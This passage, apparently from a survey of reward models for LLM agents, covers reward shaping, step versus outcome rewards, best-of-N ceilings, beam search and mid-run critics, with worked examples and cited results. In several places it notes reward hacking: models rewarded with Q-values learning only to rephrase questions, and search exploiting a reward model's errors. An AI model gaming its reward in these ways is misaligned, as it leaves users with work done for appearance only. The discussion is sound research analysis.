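where R is the original reward for the step and the maximum is over the next action, a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the same equation with reward R + F and values Q* − Φ. Every action in state s loses the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any extra reward without this form, there are environments in which it changes which policy is best.

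Without discounting, the theorem requires every run to end and Φ to be zero at the end. If the run in the table hits a turn limit on the product page and the developer forgets to subtract the last 0.80, the agent keeps +0.30 for reaching that page and stalling.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it. If Φ equals the value of the best policy, the immediate expected reward is enough to identify the best action. A poor Φ may not help. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms, adding shaping rewards produces the same updates as starting the estimates of Q at Φ, so shaping helps in the same way as a good initial estimate. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit also depends on the initial Q-values and the original rewards, and that adding a constant to Φ can make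 the shaping more effective.

### When a change in Q is an advantage

The change in Q from one step to the next, which Xi and colleagues call progress, has two parts:

Q(hₜ, yₜ) − Q(hₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁) = [Q(hₜ, yₜ) − V(hₜ)] + [V(hₜ) − Q(hₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)].

The first bracket is the advantage of the new action. The second bracket is how much better or worse the last observation was than expected. It is zero if the environment is predictable and gives no reward before the end, as Xi and colleagues assume. This assumption is natural in mathematics, where the next state is the text so far plus the new step.

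In the shop example, the purchase got +0.10 because the page happened to show the right mug. If the page had shown a red one, going back to keep looking would have got −0.10, even though it was the right decision. Counting this luck may be useful when choosing which of several partial runs to continue, because a lucky position is still a better position, but it is a mistake when judging the decision itself.

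Using Q itself as a step reward is worse. If an agent on the right product page rereads it three times before buying, and Q stays at 0.80 throughout, the Q-values add up to 3.20, compared with 0.80 for buying at once. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this kind of reward can fail even when every run has the same length. In their example, the policy with the highest total Q is worse than the best policy by at least a third of the full range of rewards. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report a similar failure in mathematics in *Rewarding Progress*, where models trained on the Q-values of a strong solver learned only to rephrase the question.

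At a single history, choosing the action with the highest Q is safe because Q and the advantage rank the actions identically. Adding up Q-values across a run causes the problem.

Adding up advantages works. Write J(π) for the expected final reward of policy π, and A^μ for the advantage measured with some other fixed policy, μ. Then

J(π) − J(μ) = E_π[Σ A^μ(hₜ, yₜ)].

J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so the policy that maximises the sum is also the best policy for the task. Jia and colleagues bound the loss from estimation errors. If a reward model's mean squared error is ε and runs have H steps, a policy that is optimal for the model scores at most 2H√(Cε) below the best policy, where C is the largest factor by which any policy can over-represent a step relative to the data used to measure the error. With 20 steps, C = 2 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01 (ε = 0.0001), the bound is 0.57 on a scale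 from 0 to 1, which is too loose to guarantee much for long runs.

### The ceiling on selection

A reward model can also help without any training, by choosing among finished attempts. Suppose 30% of attempts succeed, and a scorer accepts 80% of the successful attempts and 20% of the failed ones. It accepts 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of all attempts correctly and 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% by mistake. Among accepted attempts, the success rate is 0.24/0.38 = 63%.

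If the developer samples N attempts and picks one accepted attempt at random, or any attempt if the scorer rejects them all, the success rate is

0.632 − 0.62ᴺ × (0.632 − 0.097),

where 0.62 is the chance that the scorer rejects an attempt and 0.097 is the success rate among rejected ones.

| Attempts | Imperfect scorer | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 83.2% |
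| 10 | 62.7% | 97.2% |
| 20 | 63.2% | 99.9% |

Taking more samples makes it more likely that the scorer accepts something, but an accepted attempt is no more likely to be good. The odds that it is good are the odds of success before scoring, 3 to 7, multiplied by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, 80/20 = 4. That gives odds of 12 to 7, or a ceiling of 63%. Accepting every good attempt would raise the ceiling only to 68%, while cutting false acceptances from 20% to 5% would raise it to 87%. On a harder task, where 5% of attempts succeed, the original scorer's ceiling is 17%.

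The calculation is optimistic for a real benchmark because it assumes that attempts are independent and that all tasks are equally hard. Under these assumptions, the software-repair agent that solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single try would solve 88% at least once in five tries. It actually solved 52.9%, because it kept failing the same hard tasks. A scorer is also likely to repeat a mistake if several attempts contain the same convincing error.

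A scorer with graded scores can beat the 63% ceiling if its highest scores are more reliable than its acceptances are on average. Its results can also get worse as N grows, which is over-optimisation without any training. If 1% of attempts are failures that get the top score, selection picks one of them 5% of the time with five samples and 63% of the time with 100.

Scoring steps can help because it changes which attempts get finished. Suppose a task has four steps that must all be right, and each is right 74% of the time, which again gives a 30% success rate. With the same error rates as before, choosing between two candidates at every step succeeds 54% of the time, while choosing between two complete runs succeeds 43% of the time. Both methods generate eight steps. The advantage depends on being able to compare candidates before committing to one, and on judging a step as accurately as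 a finished run.

### One final reward for many steps

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO raise or lower the probability of each step in proportion to a weight. If a run has only a final reward, every step gets the same weight, typically the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward.

The agent succeeds 55% of the time from the shop's search results, and opening the page raises this to 70%. The correct average weight for opening the page is therefore +0.15, and an exact advantage would give this value in every run. The weight based on a single run's outcome is instead +0.45 if the purchase succeeds and −0.55 if it fails. Its standard deviation is 0.46, three times the average, so about 37 runs must open the page before the average weight is two standard errors above zero.

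Longer runs make this worse. The final reward equals V(h₁) plus all the advantages and all the luck in the observations. These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final reward, which is at most 0.25 for a reward of 0 or 1. In a 64-step run, the root-mean-square advantage therefore can't exceed √(0.25/64) = 0.0625, so most steps must matter little, though a few can matter a lot. If the agent succeeds half the time, detecting an advantage of 0.0625 at the same standard would take about 256 examples.

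A step-level reward model's errors have to be small compared with the advantages of the steps it scores. A model that is consistently wrong by 0.1 about some kind of step can reverse the sign of a true advantage of 0.06, and averaging over more runs won't remove the error.

Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG-R1*, state the problem as a theorem about "error amplification". If a run succeeds despite a bad step, an update based only on the outcome raises the probability of that step. This is true of a single update if we ignore GRPO's comparison with the group. But training need not keep reinforcing the bad step, because the final reward is a noisy signal about it rather than a systematically wrong one. For example, ordering a mug without looking gets a weight of +0.45 in the 40% of runs where it succeeds and −0.55 in the other 60%, for an average of −0.15.

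Potential-based rewards act as a baseline that varies by step. When they are summed from step t to the end, the weight on the action at step t becomes the final reward minus Φ(hₜ). A baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, and a good one makes the update less noisy. The luck in Xi and colleagues' progress measure is also fixed before the agent chooses its next action, so if the values are exact, it adds noise but no bias to that action's update.

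### Groups in which every attempt gets the same reward

GRPO gives attempt i in a group the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

If every attempt receives the same reward, the numerator is zero for all of them. The denominator would be zero too, so implementations add a small constant to it. The reward then has no effect on the update, but Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) point out in *VeriGate* that the penalty for moving away from a reference model remains, so training on such a group can undo earlier learning.

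If an agent succeeds with probability p on each of G independent attempts, the chance that all the attempts get the same reward is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of four, this is 25% if the agent succeeds 30% of the time, and 81% if it succeeds 5% of the time. For groups of eight, the chances are 6% and 66%. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model received no reward on 41.7% of the problems in MATH and 79.2% of those in a harder set. After one pass through the training data, the shares were still 39.3% and 77.5%.

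Step rewards can distinguish between attempts that get the same final reward. In the group below, all four attempts to buy the mug failed. One fixed check gives 0.5 for opening the product page at step 1, and another gives 0.5 for quoting the mug's price at step 2. As in Xu and colleagues' work, the advantage at each step compares the scores that each attempt collects from that step on and divides the difference by the sample standard deviation.

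| Attempt | Final reward | Step 1 score | Step 2 score | Advantage from outcome alone | Advantage at step 1 | Advantage at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.22 | +1.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 | −0.50 |

At step 1, for example, the attempts' remaining rewards total 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the first attempt's advantage is (1.0 − 0.5)/0.41 = +1.22.

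Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the weight the developer gave to step scores. Apart from a tiny constant, a weight of 1% produces the same update as a weight of 99%. If a learned reward model's scores differ only by noise, the noise produces a full-sized update, with no difference in outcomes to correct it.

This use of step scores is also hard to combine with the shaping theorem. Potential-based rewards add up to the same amount, −Φ(h₁), in every attempt, so if a developer gives GRPO only their total for each attempt, the attempts stay tied. Breaking the tie with totals requires rewards that lack the theorem's guarantee. The developer can instead give each step its own change in value, but this is safe only as far as the value estimates are accurate.

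Agrawal and colleagues limit the risk by using a reward model only in groups where every attempt failed. For each step, they add up the model's scores from that step to the end of the attempt, then compare these sums across the group. They prove that multiplying all the sums by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, leaves the update unchanged. But inflating the score of every step by the same amount favours long attempts, because they have more scores to add up. Even without inflation, an attempt with ten steps scoring 0.5 each has a sum of 5.0 at its first step, higher than the 3.6 for an attempt with four steps scoring 0.9 each.

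### The case that outcome rewards are enough

Noise and tied groups are problems with particular training methods, and don't prove that outcome rewards contain too little information. Jia and colleagues studied how many runs any method would need, and found that learning from outcome rewards takes no more runs than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of the run's length.

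Their method uses a fixed set of runs, collected by some policy, with only the total reward R for each. It finds the step-reward function r that best explains the totals, by minimising

Σ_runs (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²,

and then trains a policy as if those step rewards were real. The obvious objection is that a new policy will produce runs unlike those in the data. If the data come from choosing at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, a policy that always takes the first action produces its run about a million times as often as the data policy does. If both actions lead to the same next state, however, the new policy takes any single action in a given state only twice as often.

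The proof shows that the second, much smaller ratio is the one that matters. Step-reward errors that cancel within the runs in the data can also cancel in new runs, though in principle they could reappear. Suppose, for example, that several routes lead to the same page and several lead away from it. If the fitted function overrates one route in by 0.2, it must underrate every common route out by 0.2 for the totals to fit, and so it must overrate every other common route in by 0.2. The individual step rewards are wrong, but the errors cancel in any combination of these routes, including combinations that are rare in the data.

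With C for the largest such ratio at any single step, |𝓡| for the number of candidate reward functions and δ for the allowed chance of failure, the error in estimating a policy's expected reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) √(C log(|𝓡|/δ)/n)

after n runs. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms. This also answers part of the earlier worry about implicit rewards, whose step scores the totals don't pin down. Comparing policies doesn't require them to be individually right.

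A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), studies a learner that collects its own data. To find a policy within ε of the best, its algorithm needs a number of runs that grows as H³/ε², multiplied by measures of how varied the environment and the candidate functions are. This is within roughly a factor of H of the number needed by a standard method that sees every step's reward.

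The proof requires different routes to meet in the same state, which limits how far it applies to language-model agents. If the state is the whole history, routes never meet, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the small ratio then equals the large one. The guarantee for step-by-step rewards worsens in the same way, so the two kinds of supervision remain on par, but neither has a useful guarantee. The result helps only if the agent has a more compact description of its situation, such as the current page and the contents of the basket.

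The theorem's other limit is that it defines "process supervision" as seeing the individual step rewards that add up to the total reward. If a task rewards only final success, the step rewards are 0, 0, …, R, and revealing them adds no information. A person who marks a purchase as careless, or a check that the agent asked a patient's permission, supplies information that the total doesn't contain, so the theorem doesn't show that such labels are unnecessary.

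### The case for step rewards

Chen and colleagues also found a two-step problem in which the gap is very large, even though the learner already knows how the environment responds. The reward depends on d unknown numbers. A learner that sees both steps' rewards needs about d²/ε² runs, while one that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with d. With only the total, the problem is as hard as a search in which a guess reveals almost nothing unless it is close to the answer. This doesn't contradict their positive result, whose bound also becomes exponentially large in such a varied environment.

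They also show that training a reward model on total rewards and then exploring with it can fail completely, because the learner may get stuck collecting runs that don't correct the model. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together. The theory therefore gives less support than its headline result suggests to the common practice of training a reward model separately.

The argument of Setlur and colleagues is about exploration. The bound of Jia and colleagues is useful only if the data already cover the steps a good policy would take. A weak policy may almost never produce a success, so its own advantages are close to zero and its groups are tied. Setlur and colleagues propose measuring progress with a different policy, μ, which they call the prover. The weight on each step becomes

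Q^π(hₜ, yₜ) + α A^μ(hₜ, yₜ),

where π is the policy in training and α is a positive constant. If μ is π itself, subtracting the baseline V^π leaves (1 + α) times the ordinary advantage. The average update then points in the same direction as with outcome rewards alone, so a step-level model of the agent's own advantages can reduce noise but can't add a new direction.

A prover can make a small difference between steps easier to detect, such as when one step leads to success 2% of the time and another 6%. The prover finishes the task K times from each step and keeps a success if there is one, which raises a success rate of q to 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ.

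| K | After the first step | After the second step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 7.8% | 21.9% | 14.2 points |
| 32 | 47.6% | 86.2% | 38.6 points |
| 256 | 99.4% | 100.0% | 0.6 points |

A prover that is too strong succeeds after both good and bad steps, so its success rate can't distinguish them. Setlur and colleagues prove that the agent's guaranteed improvement grows with how much A^μ varies among the agent's actions, and shrinks if the actions that are good for the prover differ from those that are good for the agent. A prover weaker than the agent can still help. In a test where the model had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens, exact progress rewards brought it to 100% success in 350 updates, while outcome rewards alone were ineffective. Only provers of intermediate strength helped.

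The gain depends on giving up the shaping guarantee. In a predictable environment, summing A^μ from a step to the end of the run gives the final reward minus V^μ(hₜ), and V^μ(hₜ) acts only as a baseline. Setlur and colleagues count only the immediate change in value, so a step can earn credit in a run that later fails. This speeds up exploration, but it can mislead an agent that can't do what the prover would do next. In the shop, opening the page helps only an agent that will go back if it sees the wrong mug.

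*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares step and outcome supervision for a learner that must judge whether a chain of reasoning steps reaches the right answer. In its example, a compliance assistant works through 12 legal steps, so each training example needs 12 labels with step supervision and one with outcome supervision. Step supervision therefore reduces the total number of labels only if it cuts the number of training examples more than twelvefold. A smaller cut is worthwhile only if step labels are cheap or the runs themselves are expensive.

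*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports outcome rewards by giving conditions under which a model trained only on outcomes must learn about the steps. If the steps largely determine the outcome, and the model can predict it accurately after writing out its thoughts but couldn't have guessed it beforehand, then the thoughts must contain information about which steps were right.

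The last condition often doesn't hold for agents. Suppose half of all purchases are careful and succeed 80% of the time, and the rest are careless and succeed 40% of the time. Knowing the outcome perfectly gives only 0.12 bits of information about whether a purchase was careful, out of the 1 bit needed to be certain. If careful work succeeded 95% of the time and careless work 5%, as might happen in mathematics, the outcome would give 0.71 bits.

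Both cases also assume that the learner can see everything relevant about the state. Zhang shows what can happen when it can't. Suppose a shop has two hidden versions of its site, and some cue missing from the log always leads the agent to a checkout button that works, so every run succeeds. The same log could result whether the first button works on both versions and the second on only one, or the reverse. No reward model trained on that log could determine which button is better, however many runs it contained. Restoring the site to the same state and trying both buttons would show which is better, but a developer usually can't do that with a live shop.

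## Experiments in which a reward model chooses what the agent does

A reward model can choose among an agent's actions or attempts, or send it criticism during a run, without changing the agent's weights. Both methods have raised success rates in experiments, but they have also made some agents perform worse than they did without the reward model.

### Four procedures and what they need

In best-of-N over whole trajectories, the agent attempts the task N times from the start, and the developer keeps the attempt that the reward model scores highest. This suits software repair, because each attempt can run in its own copy of the repository and only the chosen patch is used. In a live shop, however, the agent could buy the same item in every attempt before the reward model chooses one.

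Best-of-N at each step avoids this problem. The agent samples N possible next steps, the reward model scores them all before any of them runs, and the agent carries out only the one with the highest score. The scores should therefore estimate Q.

Step-level beam search keeps several partial runs going at once. In Xia and colleagues' version, the agent samples W₁ × W₂ first actions and the search keeps the W₁ with the highest scores. The agent then samples W₂ next actions from each of these, the search keeps the best W₁ overall, and this repeats until all the remaining runs end. With W₁ = W₂ = 5, the agent writes 25 candidates per step, about five times as much text as in best-of-5. If two surviving actions continue the same partial run, the developer has to copy its environment at that point or rebuild it by replaying the earlier actions.

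A critic instead adds text to the agent's context, either a warning alone or a written explanation like those Agent-RRM produces. Some systems also undo the agent's last action and let it try again.

| Procedure | What the model judges | What the environment must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N over whole runs | Finished attempts | Several separate starts, with only the chosen result taking effect |
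| Best-of-N at each step | Proposed actions | Nothing special |
| Step-level beam search | The newest actions of several partial runs | Copying a run in progress or replaying it exactly |
| Criticism added to the context | The run so far | Nothing special |
| Criticism with rollback | The newest action | Undoing that action |

Xia and colleagues and Xi and colleagues report some of their best results with beam search, which Choudhury calls impractical for agents because "future states cannot be enumerated in advance". Both groups can use it because they test in simulators. Xi and colleagues assume a predictable simulator, in which replaying the same clicks always leads to the same page. Choudhury also tests in a simulator, ALFWorld, where beam search worked for Xia and colleagues. The disagreement is therefore about which environments a method should be designed for.

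Beam search needs copies of the environment in which to try actions, but not a list of all possible future states. If the environment is unpredictable, the search will favour actions that happened to go well in the copies. For example, if a developer searches in a simulated shop and then repeats the selected actions in the real one, the real shop may respond differently. Choudhury instead chooses among candidates at each step, which raised the success of successive ALFWorld agents by 3 to 10 points.

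### AgentRM on nine benchmarks

Xia and colleagues trained their reward models on WebShop, ALFWorld and Sciworld, then tested them on these and six other benchmarks. The agent was an 8-billion-parameter model with no extra training. On most benchmarks, the score is the share of the task completed.

The explicit reward model, which has a scalar head, raised the weighted average from 52.7 for a single attempt with greedy decoding (no random sampling) to 61.5 for the best of five. The implicit model reached 54.7, and an untrained language model acting as judge reached 52.1, slightly worse than greedy decoding. Beam search with the explicit model reached 63.3. The table gives the change from greedy decoding in points.

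| Benchmark | Best of 5, explicit | Best of 5, implicit | Best of 5, untrained judge | Beam search, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.2 | +6.6 |
| ALFWorld | +16.6 | +10.7 | +7.9 | +21.3 |
| Sciworld | +1.6 | −13.1 | −19.2 | +3.2 |
| BabyAI | +18.5 | +6.1 | +6.2 | +19.1 |
| Jericho | +7.5 | +0.8 | −2.2 | +6.6 |
| PDDL | −4.4 | −11.7 | −14.8 | +3.7 |
| Maze | +28.0 | +16.0 | +20.0 | +20.0 |
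| ToolQuery | +6.0 | +5.1 | +7.0 | +3.2 |
| ToolOperation | +2.3 | −2.8 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Weighted average | +8.8 | +2.0 | −0.6 | +10.6 |

The explicit model helped on eight of the nine benchmarks, including five it had not been trained on. The exception was PDDL, a set of planning games. On PDDL, the explicit model's results kept improving as the number of candidates rose towards 128, while the implicit model's eventually fell.

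The negative figures may reflect random sampling rather than poor choices by a reward model. Best-of-5 needs varied attempts, so the agent has to sample at random, which can produce worse attempts than greedy decoding. On Sciworld, where the score fell 19.2 points with the untrained judge, the five candidates may have been poor on average. Comparing the chosen attempt with one picked at random from the five would separate the effect of sampling from the effect of selection.

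Beam search scored 1.8 points higher than best-of-5, but this gain is also hard to interpret because beam search generated about five times as much text. Choosing among 25 complete attempts would be a fairer comparison.

The gains were larger for an agent of the same size fine-tuned on the three training benchmarks.

| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld | Sciworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61.4 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
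| Best of 5, untrained judge | 60.5 | 64.9 | 62.3 |
| Best of 5, implicit model | 66.4 | 94.8 | 70.6 |
| Best of 5, explicit model | 71.0 | 94.8 | 76.1 |
| Beam search, explicit model | 75.3 | 96.3 | 82.6 |

The explicit model was trained on this agent's runs, so it was scoring familiar behaviour. It also raised the average scores of agents whose runs it had not been trained on. For a 70-billion-parameter agent, best-of-5 raised the average from 62.4 to 74.9, a gain of 12.6 points before rounding, and scores improved on every benchmark. For a 1-billion-parameter agent, the average rose by only 2.9 points, and scores fell on four benchmarks. A plausible reason is that a stronger agent more often produces at least one good attempt for the reward model to select.

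With Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, the average score rose by 7.2 points, but its ToolQuery score fell from 80.0 to 48.3. The drop is far too large to be explained by the choice of 60 tasks. Either sampling made this agent's attempts much worse, or the reward model preferred its bad ones.

Xia and colleagues argue that training a reward model also generalises better than training the agent. Fine-tuning the agent on Sciworld alone raised its score there by 20.9 points but lowered it by 42.7 on WebShop and 35.1 on ALFWorld. Training a reward model on Sciworld alone and using it for best-of-5 raised the agent's score by 14.4 points on Sciworld and 4.8 on ALFWorld, and left its WebShop score unchanged. A reward model can only choose among actions that the agent proposes, so it can't replace the agent's commands with those of another game.

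### When a wider beam makes things worse

Xi and colleagues tested beam search at three widths. An 8 × 8 beam, for example, keeps eight partial runs and samples eight next actions from each. They compared their AgentPRM with an outcome reward model and with a simpler step model trained to predict the final reward from each step. The table gives success rates on WebShop, where each run has at most six steps.

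| Agent | Reward model | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Outcome model | 51.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| 3 billion parameters | Simpler step model | 50.5 | 59.0 | 54.5 |
| 3 billion parameters | AgentPRM | 61.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Outcome model | 19.5 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Simpler step model | 30.0 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | AgentPRM | 30.5 | 51.5 | 62.5 |

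Without search, the fine-tuned agent with 3 billion parameters solved 46.0% of the tasks, and the one with 0.5 billion solved 30.5%. Searching with the outcome model lowered the smaller agent's success rate, and the widest beam cut it to about a quarter of the rate without search.

A likely cause is that the outcome model was trained on finished runs but has to score unfinished ones during beam search. If it overrates some kind of partial run, a wider beam will turn up more runs of that kind, and they will displace better ones. This is over-optimisation against the reward model, even though the agent isn't being trained. On BabyAI, however, the score with the same outcome model rose from 73.8 to 78.8 as the beam widened.

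Each test set had only about 100 tasks. The 19-point lead on WebShop (76.0 against 57.0) is about three standard errors if we treat the two results as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On TextCraft, a game about crafting items, AgentPRM scored 56.7 with the larger agent and the outcome model scored 43.3, a gap of nearly two standard errors. On BabyAI, AgentPRM effectively tied with the simpler step model, 89.8 to 89.1.

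The results support beam search itself less strongly. An 8 × 8 beam and best-of-64 both generate about 64 candidates for each step of a run, so they use similar amounts of compute. With AgentPRM, the beam scored 2.0 points higher than best-of-64 on WebShop but 4.6 points lower on BabyAI and 1.3 points lower on school mathematics. The pattern was the same for a 4 × 4 beam and best-of-16. On BabyAI, the reward model may have scored partial runs less accurately than finished ones.

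### Scoring software and tool actions before they run

Most software experiments choose among finished patches, because test runs and repository copies are easy to keep separate. Choosing patches with the reward model of Shum and colleagues raised one agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%. Other systems try to avoid running many complete attempts. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) scores several candidate actions at each step and guides the agent towards those it predicts will be most useful. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores work against a written rubric and discards weak actions early to keep delays short.

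Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, trained a model specifically to compare possible next calls for agents that call many tools. In the pilot study that motivated this, they took failed runs back one step and let the agent continue, and 95% still failed. Even after going back four steps, 76% failed. They also found that at 49% of the points where the records contained different next tools in the same context, the agent preferred the tool with the lower success rate.

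The second figure suggests that an agent's preferences are a poor guide to Q. But if each recorded success rate came from only a few runs, the rates would be noisy, and noise alone would also produce disagreement half the time.

Ordinary records show only the call that the agent made, so Li and colleagues built pairs of alternatives from three sources: past runs that reached similar points, a simulator with made-up reliability rates for each tool, and a language model that imagined how each choice would turn out. For a pair with estimated values v₁ and v₂, the training loss penalises errors in both values and adds

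((V₁ − V₂) − (v₁ − v₂))²,

where V₁ and V₂ are the model's predictions. The extra term makes the model learn the difference between the choices, which is what matters for picking one. At run time, the model also estimates its own confidence, c, and the agent makes the call with the highest V × c. A call with a predicted value of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.40, so it loses to one with a value of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9, which scores 0.54.

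Across three benchmarks and two agents, the method completed 49.7% of tasks on average, as judged by GPT-4o. It beat the best competing method in each case by 2.7 to 21.6 points, with an average lead of 9.9. Choosing among actions at run time accounts for only part of the lead, because Li and colleagues also trained the agent with the comparison model's scores. The average completion rate fell to 43.7% without the model's guidance during rollouts and to 41.9% without the loss term for differences.

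In the same tests, AgentPRM, the method of Xi and colleagues, did worse than a plain ReAct agent in five of the six comparisons. Researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own, so this is weak evidence against AgentPRM. But it suggests that a step model's success on WebShop may not carry over to a collection of 15,000 tools without further work.

### Criticism in the middle of a run

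Selection only chooses among the agent's proposals, whereas a critic can point out a mistake and suggest a direction that none of them contained. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small critics to do this for software agents. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the run, checks it for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command, and writes a sentence or two of advice about each error it finds. The advice is deliberately general, such as to stop editing and find out where the error arises, and doesn't include commands or code.

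Gandhi and colleagues first trained the critics to imitate critiques written by Claude Opus 4.6. A language-model judge found that 67% of Opus's critiques were both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the small critic's. Of the small critic's critiques, 53% pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18% suggested the wrong steps. Gandhi and colleagues then had the small critic write ten critiques at each point, asked a judge to pick the best and worst, and trained the critic to prefer the best to the worst.

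The resulting 4-billion-parameter critic raised the scores of all six agents tested on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, by 5.6 to 16.0 points. For one agent, it also cut the average cost of a task from $0.07 to $0.03, because the agent finished in fewer steps. Each run with a critic began with the same steps as the run without one, which removed some of the random variation between them.

The critic also reminds the agent to submit its work once it has used 100 of its 150 steps, which may explain part of the gain. But with an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, the share of Qwen3-32B's runs that ended in a submission rose from 74.8% to 90.0%, while the share of tasks it solved rose only from 8.8% to 10.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 as critic raised the success rate to 26.8%, at more than five times the cost per task.

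The largest study of mid-run criticism, Meta's *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that watches the company's coding agents for endless loops, failed tool calls and departures from the user's instructions. About 29% of runs had at least one of these problems. The system runs in parallel to avoid slowing the agent down and adds its advice to the context as soon as the advice is ready, so the agent may take further steps before receiving it.

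In runs with a single intervention, the agent recovered 90.9% of the time. A language model counted the agent as recovered if the particular misbehaviour stopped and the agent made progress during the next 15 steps, even if it didn't complete the task. The 90.9% figure probably overstates how often one intervention is enough, because an agent that fails to recover is more likely to trigger a second intervention and so be counted in another group. In runs with several interventions, the recovery rate was about 80%.

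Nanda and colleagues provide better evidence from a 15-day trial that split live traffic equally between agents with and without the system. They report statistically significant reductions in failed tool calls, tokens per session and how often engineers had to step in. These measures don't show whether the final code was correct more often.

### Accurate predictions that don't prevent failure

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) show in *The Intervention Paradox* that a critic that predicts failure well doesn't necessarily help to prevent it. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter critic to predict from each step whether the run would fail. On new tasks, it gave a step from a failed run a higher failure score than a step from a successful run 94% of the time (an AUROC of 0.94). When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the last action or added a warning to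 the context, up to three times per run.

They tried both kinds of intervention, each with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The table compares each agent's success rate on its own with the range of its success rates across these four variants.

| Agent | HotpotQA, alone | HotpotQA, with critic | GAIA, alone | GAIA, with critic | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
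| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7–54.7 | 18.9 | 8.9–14.5 | 5.8 | 6.9–8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7–70.3 | 34.4 | 23.3–31.1 | 14.7 | 13.4–15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7–38.5 | 46.7 | 12.2–16.7 | 16.1 | 15.3–16.6 |

On HotpotQA and GAIA, no variant beat the agent alone, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 points. GAIA had only 30 tasks, but the losses for MiniMax-M2.1 are too large to be due to chance. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, the largest gain was 2.8 points.

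An intervention can rescue a run that was going to fail, but it can also break one that was going to succeed. Let p be the agent's failure rate on its own, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it breaks. The change in the success rate is then

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks, and a critic rescues 20% of the failures and breaks 10% of the successes. It gains six tasks and loses seven. The same critic would help an agent that solves only 40 tasks, because it would gain 12 and lose four.

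AUROC doesn't measure r or d. Even when a critic correctly predicts that a run will fail, the warning doesn't help if the agent has no better action to try. Even a few false alarms do damage if the agent reacts badly to them. MiniMax-M2.1 recovered after only 12% of interventions, about half the rate of GLM-4.7.

In the HotpotQA runs that Vasudev and colleagues examined, all the harm came from interventions at the first or second step, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. In a typical case, the system undid a correct answer. The agent took this to mean the answer was wrong and started an unnecessary search, which set off more interventions. In the shop, a false alarm just as the agent is about to buy the right mug could send it back to the search results until it runs out of turns.

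Improving the critic didn't solve the problem. A critic with 14 billion parameters was no better at predicting failure, probably because the training data covered only two benchmarks. Changing the threshold for intervening still left Qwen-3-8B at least three points below its baseline on HotpotQA. Random interventions, made as often as the critic's, gave 49.0%, compared with 51.0% for the critic at its usual threshold in the same test. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation raised Qwen-3-8B's score from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

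Vasudev and colleagues also estimated how much a critic with perfect foresight would gain by intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail. On HotpotQA, it would gain 4.0 to 7.7 points, while a perfect choice between two finished attempts would gain 6.7 to 11.0. They recommend selection whenever d is larger than r. Both estimates assume perfect judgement, and the limit on intervention applies to a simple undo, so better advice could rescue more runs.

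### Stopping an action before it happens

In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) train a critic to judge whether intervening is worthwhile rather than whether the run will fail. Their system, HiSentinel, reads each command that a coding agent proposes before it runs. It can let the command through, block it and suggest a correction, or pause to ask a person for missing information. If the agent is already fixing a small error it made, HiSentinel should let it continue.

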